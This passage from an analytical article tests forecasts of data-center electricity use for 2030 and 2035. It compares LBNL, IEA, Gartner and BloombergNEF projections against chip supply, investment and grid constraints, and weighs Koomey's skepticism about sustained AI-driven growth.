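To get the ends of the range, 521 and 843 TWh, LBNL combined these changes and moved two of the inputs a little further. It calls this a "stress test" and considers it unlikely that all the inputs would reach their extremes together. LBNL deliberately left out technical breakthroughs, market shifts, new regulation, and shortages of equipment or grid power. It also kept the number of conventional servers at 29.6 million in every case, although the forecast of server shipments had recently risen.

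Chip orders are of little use for judging forecasts for 2030, because those known in late 2025 extend to late 2027 at most. LBNL expects yearly shipments of AI chips to grow from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. If shipments grow steadily and chips last five years, about 70% of the chips running in 2030 will have shipped in 2028 or later, after the period those orders cover.

LBNL researchers have made two earlier forecasts that looked four years ahead, the EPA's 2007 forecast and their own in 2016. If the 649 TWh forecast for 2030 is as far off as the worse score for each (1.8 and 0.69), US data centers will use between 360 and 940 TWh that year. Two cases are too few to assign this range a probability, but it is almost twice as wide as the published range and probably closer to the true uncertainty.

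The forecast for data centers' share of national electricity is even less certain, because it also depends on total US use. LBNL's 11.8% relies on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the grid. That forecast implies that total US electricity use will grow by about 5% a year from 2024 to 2030, but according to Koomey it grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. If use outside data centers stayed flat, the same 649 TWh for data centers would be 14% of the total.

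### Six checks

A reader without access to the model can still test a forecast:

1. Identify the quantity: the area, the year, the unit, whether it covers AI or all data centers, and whether the publisher offers it as a central forecast, a scenario or an upper limit.
2. Recover the growth rate. Divide the forecast by the latest outcome estimate, take the root for the number of years, and compare the result with recent growth.
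3. Work out what the forecast requires in chips, money and power, and whether anyone can supply them.
4. Find the efficiency assumption. If the publisher doesn't give one, estimate how much more computing the forecast implies.
5. Look up earlier editions for the same target year.
6. Ask who gains from a high or a low number.

Gartner's projection of 1,200 TWh and the IEA's of 950 TWh are a good pair to test because both cover all the world's data centers in 2030. They are the highest and lowest current projections for that year.

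Gartner (2026) puts use in 2025 at 447 TWh, 8% below the IEA's estimate, so its forecast implies growth of 22% a year, compared with 14% for the IEA's. Actual growth in 2025 was 17%, so Gartner expects growth to speed up and the IEA expects it to slow down.

Almost all the growth in Gartner's forecast comes from AI. It expects conventional servers to go from 193 TWh in 2025 to only 200 in 2027, while AI servers go from 95 TWh in 2025 to 175 in 2026. If conventional servers keep growing by about 2% a year, and cooling, storage and networks keep their present third of the total, AI servers would use about 570 TWh in 2030, six times as much as in 2025. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use about 465 TWh in 2030, including cooling, or three times as much as in 2025. It expects conventional data centers to grow by about 40%.

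AI servers need high-bandwidth memory, and analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Gartner's implied 570 TWh is an average draw of 65 GW. If servers average half their rated power and last five years, manufacturers would have to ship 26 GW of them a year from 2026 to 2030. If they average a third, which is closer to LBNL's assumptions, manufacturers would have to ship 39 GW a year. For Gartner's forecast to hold, either servers must average about half their rated power or memory output must increase greatly after 2027. Such an increase is possible because a new memory factory takes about two years to start production.

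The IEA's assumption that manufacturers will ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030 looks cautious. The memory supply already allows more than that, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to ease.

**Money.** The IEA estimates that its projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year. The largest cloud companies and their newer competitors plan to spend $715 billion in 2026 alone, so spending would hardly have to grow. Gartner expects an increase in electricity use 1.6 times as large. At the same cost per terawatt-hour, that would take about $6.3 trillion, and those companies would have to raise their spending by nearly 30% a year after 2026 to cover it. (The true requirement is lower, since other companies build data centers too.)

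Gartner itself warns that the grid won't be able to supply enough power. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. In many places a grid connection takes five to ten years, so a developer who applies there now will not connect by 2030. Some developers are building their own gas plants instead. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power could supply data centers by 2030. Running without pause, those plants would provide at most 240 TWh a year, about a third of the growth that Gartner expects.

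The IEA reports that leading AI chips do 30–40% more work per watt each year. If that continues, a threefold increase in AI's electricity use by 2030 means 11 to 16 times as much computing as in 2025, and Gartner's sixfold increase means 22 to 32 times as much. Better software would further increase the number of tasks this computing could handle. Simple chatbot questions can't account for so much computing. In *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) calculates that the electricity data centers use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

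Both forecasts therefore depend on uses that take more electricity, above all agents. The IEA's indicative figures for chip electricity are 0.05 watt-hours for a short answer from a medium-sized model and 50 watt-hours for an agent that reasons at length, a thousand times as much. If companies find that agents aren't worth their cost, even the IEA's forecast is probably too high.

The best reason for caution about Gartner's forecast is how much it has changed since the previous edition. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) projected 980 TWh for 2030. Seven months later, its projection for 2030 was at least 22% higher, although its estimate for 2025 had hardly changed. The IEA's base case has barely changed in a year, though a stable forecast can still be wrong. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by one of the reviewers of the IEA's 2025 study, notes that the only significant revision was a lower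 near-term path for the "Lift-Off" case, the IEA's highest.

Gartner has a financial interest in forecasting scarce power, because such a forecast makes the advice it sells to companies that buy technology more valuable. The IEA works for governments and has no obvious financial interest in a high or low forecast.

The IEA's projection easily passes the supply checks and could be too low if investors keep paying for growth. Gartner's is possible only if spending keeps rising quickly and memory makers expand on time.

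### Is AI different?

Forecasters have a better starting point now than in 1999 or 2015. The IEA's and Gartner's estimates of the energy used by the world's data centers in 2025 differ by 8%, whereas several of the famous overestimates began at about two to three times the real level. The remaining uncertainty is about growth, and the case for forecasting fast growth is stronger than it used to be.

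Today's analysts can point to orders for particular chips and to buildings that satellites can photograph, whereas Huber and Mills pointed to spending on information technology in general. The memory shortage is also evidence of demand. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Governments are also encouraging data centers. At least 37 US states offer them tax incentives, and the European Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years.

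But orders reflect companies' expectations, and investors have become less sure that these will pay off. The stock market value of the largest cloud companies rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025 and then stalled. Smaller AI cloud companies lost almost all their gains. The big companies will put nearly all the cash they generate in 2026 into capital spending, and AI companies borrowed about $200 billion in 2025. If lenders lose confidence, construction could slow within a year or two, well before 2030.

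China is a small example of such a reversal. Officials there, including the president, have warned against overinvestment, and developers have canceled many projects. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in one quarter of 2025.

A shortage of memory or transformers caps growth for a few years but leaves unmet demand, so energy use can keep rising after the shortage ends. A loss of funding leaves no such demand to drive later growth. Physical shortages are therefore a good reason to doubt the highest forecasts for 2030, but they are weak evidence against high forecasts for 2035.

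In August 2026 Koomey judged that the common forecasts for the United States were "likely to be at the high end of the scenario range." He expects impressive near-term growth in AI's electricity use but thinks it might not last. Besides the end of below-cost prices and the move to smaller models and specialized chips, he gave these reasons:

- Developers have already used most of the good training data.
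- Some users and communities resist AI, and local governments may withdraw subsidies or restrict construction.
- Phones and laptops could take over some of the work.

Koomey mainly disputes the assumption that AI will keep improving as companies build larger models on larger datasets. The electricity forecasts depend on that assumption less than they seem to, because LBNL assumes that training's share of AI servers' power will fall from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030, with inference making up the rest. If larger models stopped getting better, companies could still use a great deal of electricity to run the existing ones. Koomey's argument about price is stronger, because most of the projected growth depends on customers paying the full cost of inference.

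Koomey's record is a reason to take his judgment seriously, but it doesn't prove him right. He was right about the Forbes article, but he helped write the EPA forecast that was too high and the LBNL forecast that missed the growth after 2016. He says himself that nobody knows how much electricity AI will use even a few years from now. His judgment applies more to LBNL's figure of 649 TWh than to the IEA's figures, which already assume slower growth than in 2025.

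A repeat of the Forbes error looks unlikely for 2030. If the 950 TWh forecast were five times too high, the world's data centers would use less than half as much electricity in 2030 as they did in 2025. If it were 1.6 to 1.8 times too high, as the EPA's forecast was, they would use 530 to 590 TWh, or about what they are using now. For that to happen, growth would have to stop, which a financial crash could cause.

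### Ten years out

Forecasts for 2035 are based on much less data. If AI servers last five years, none of those running today will still be in use by then. Nobody has bought the servers that will be running in 2035, and most have not been designed. Analysts have no shipments of these machines to count, though they can project demand, construction and market trends.

BloombergNEF's repeated revisions of its US forecast show how much a forecast can change before its target year. *Power for AI*, by Kou and Limandibhratha, gives an early version in which data centers would use 8.6% of US electricity in 2035. By July 2026 the forecast share had risen to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware. 2035 was still nine years away, so the change can't have come from seeing the outcome.

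BloombergNEF's world figure for data centers, 2,354 TWh, is 7% of the electricity it expects the world to use in 2035. The IEA's highest case in 2025 put the data center share at about 4.4% in 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. The IEA has since said that use after 2030 could exceed its earlier expectations, which reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned BloombergNEF's report, in which BloombergNEF uses the figure to argue for connecting data centers to cleaner grid power sooner. That argument is stronger if demand is high, though it doesn't depend on the exact number.

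The forecast's growth rate of 17% a year from the 2025 level is not extreme, since it matches growth in 2025, but it would have to continue for ten years. Growth at 13% a year, the average since 2018, would give about 1,650 TWh in 2035, and growth at 8% would give about 1,050 TWh. The difference between 17% and 8% growth is about 1,300 TWh in 2035, almost three times what all the world's data centers used in 2025.
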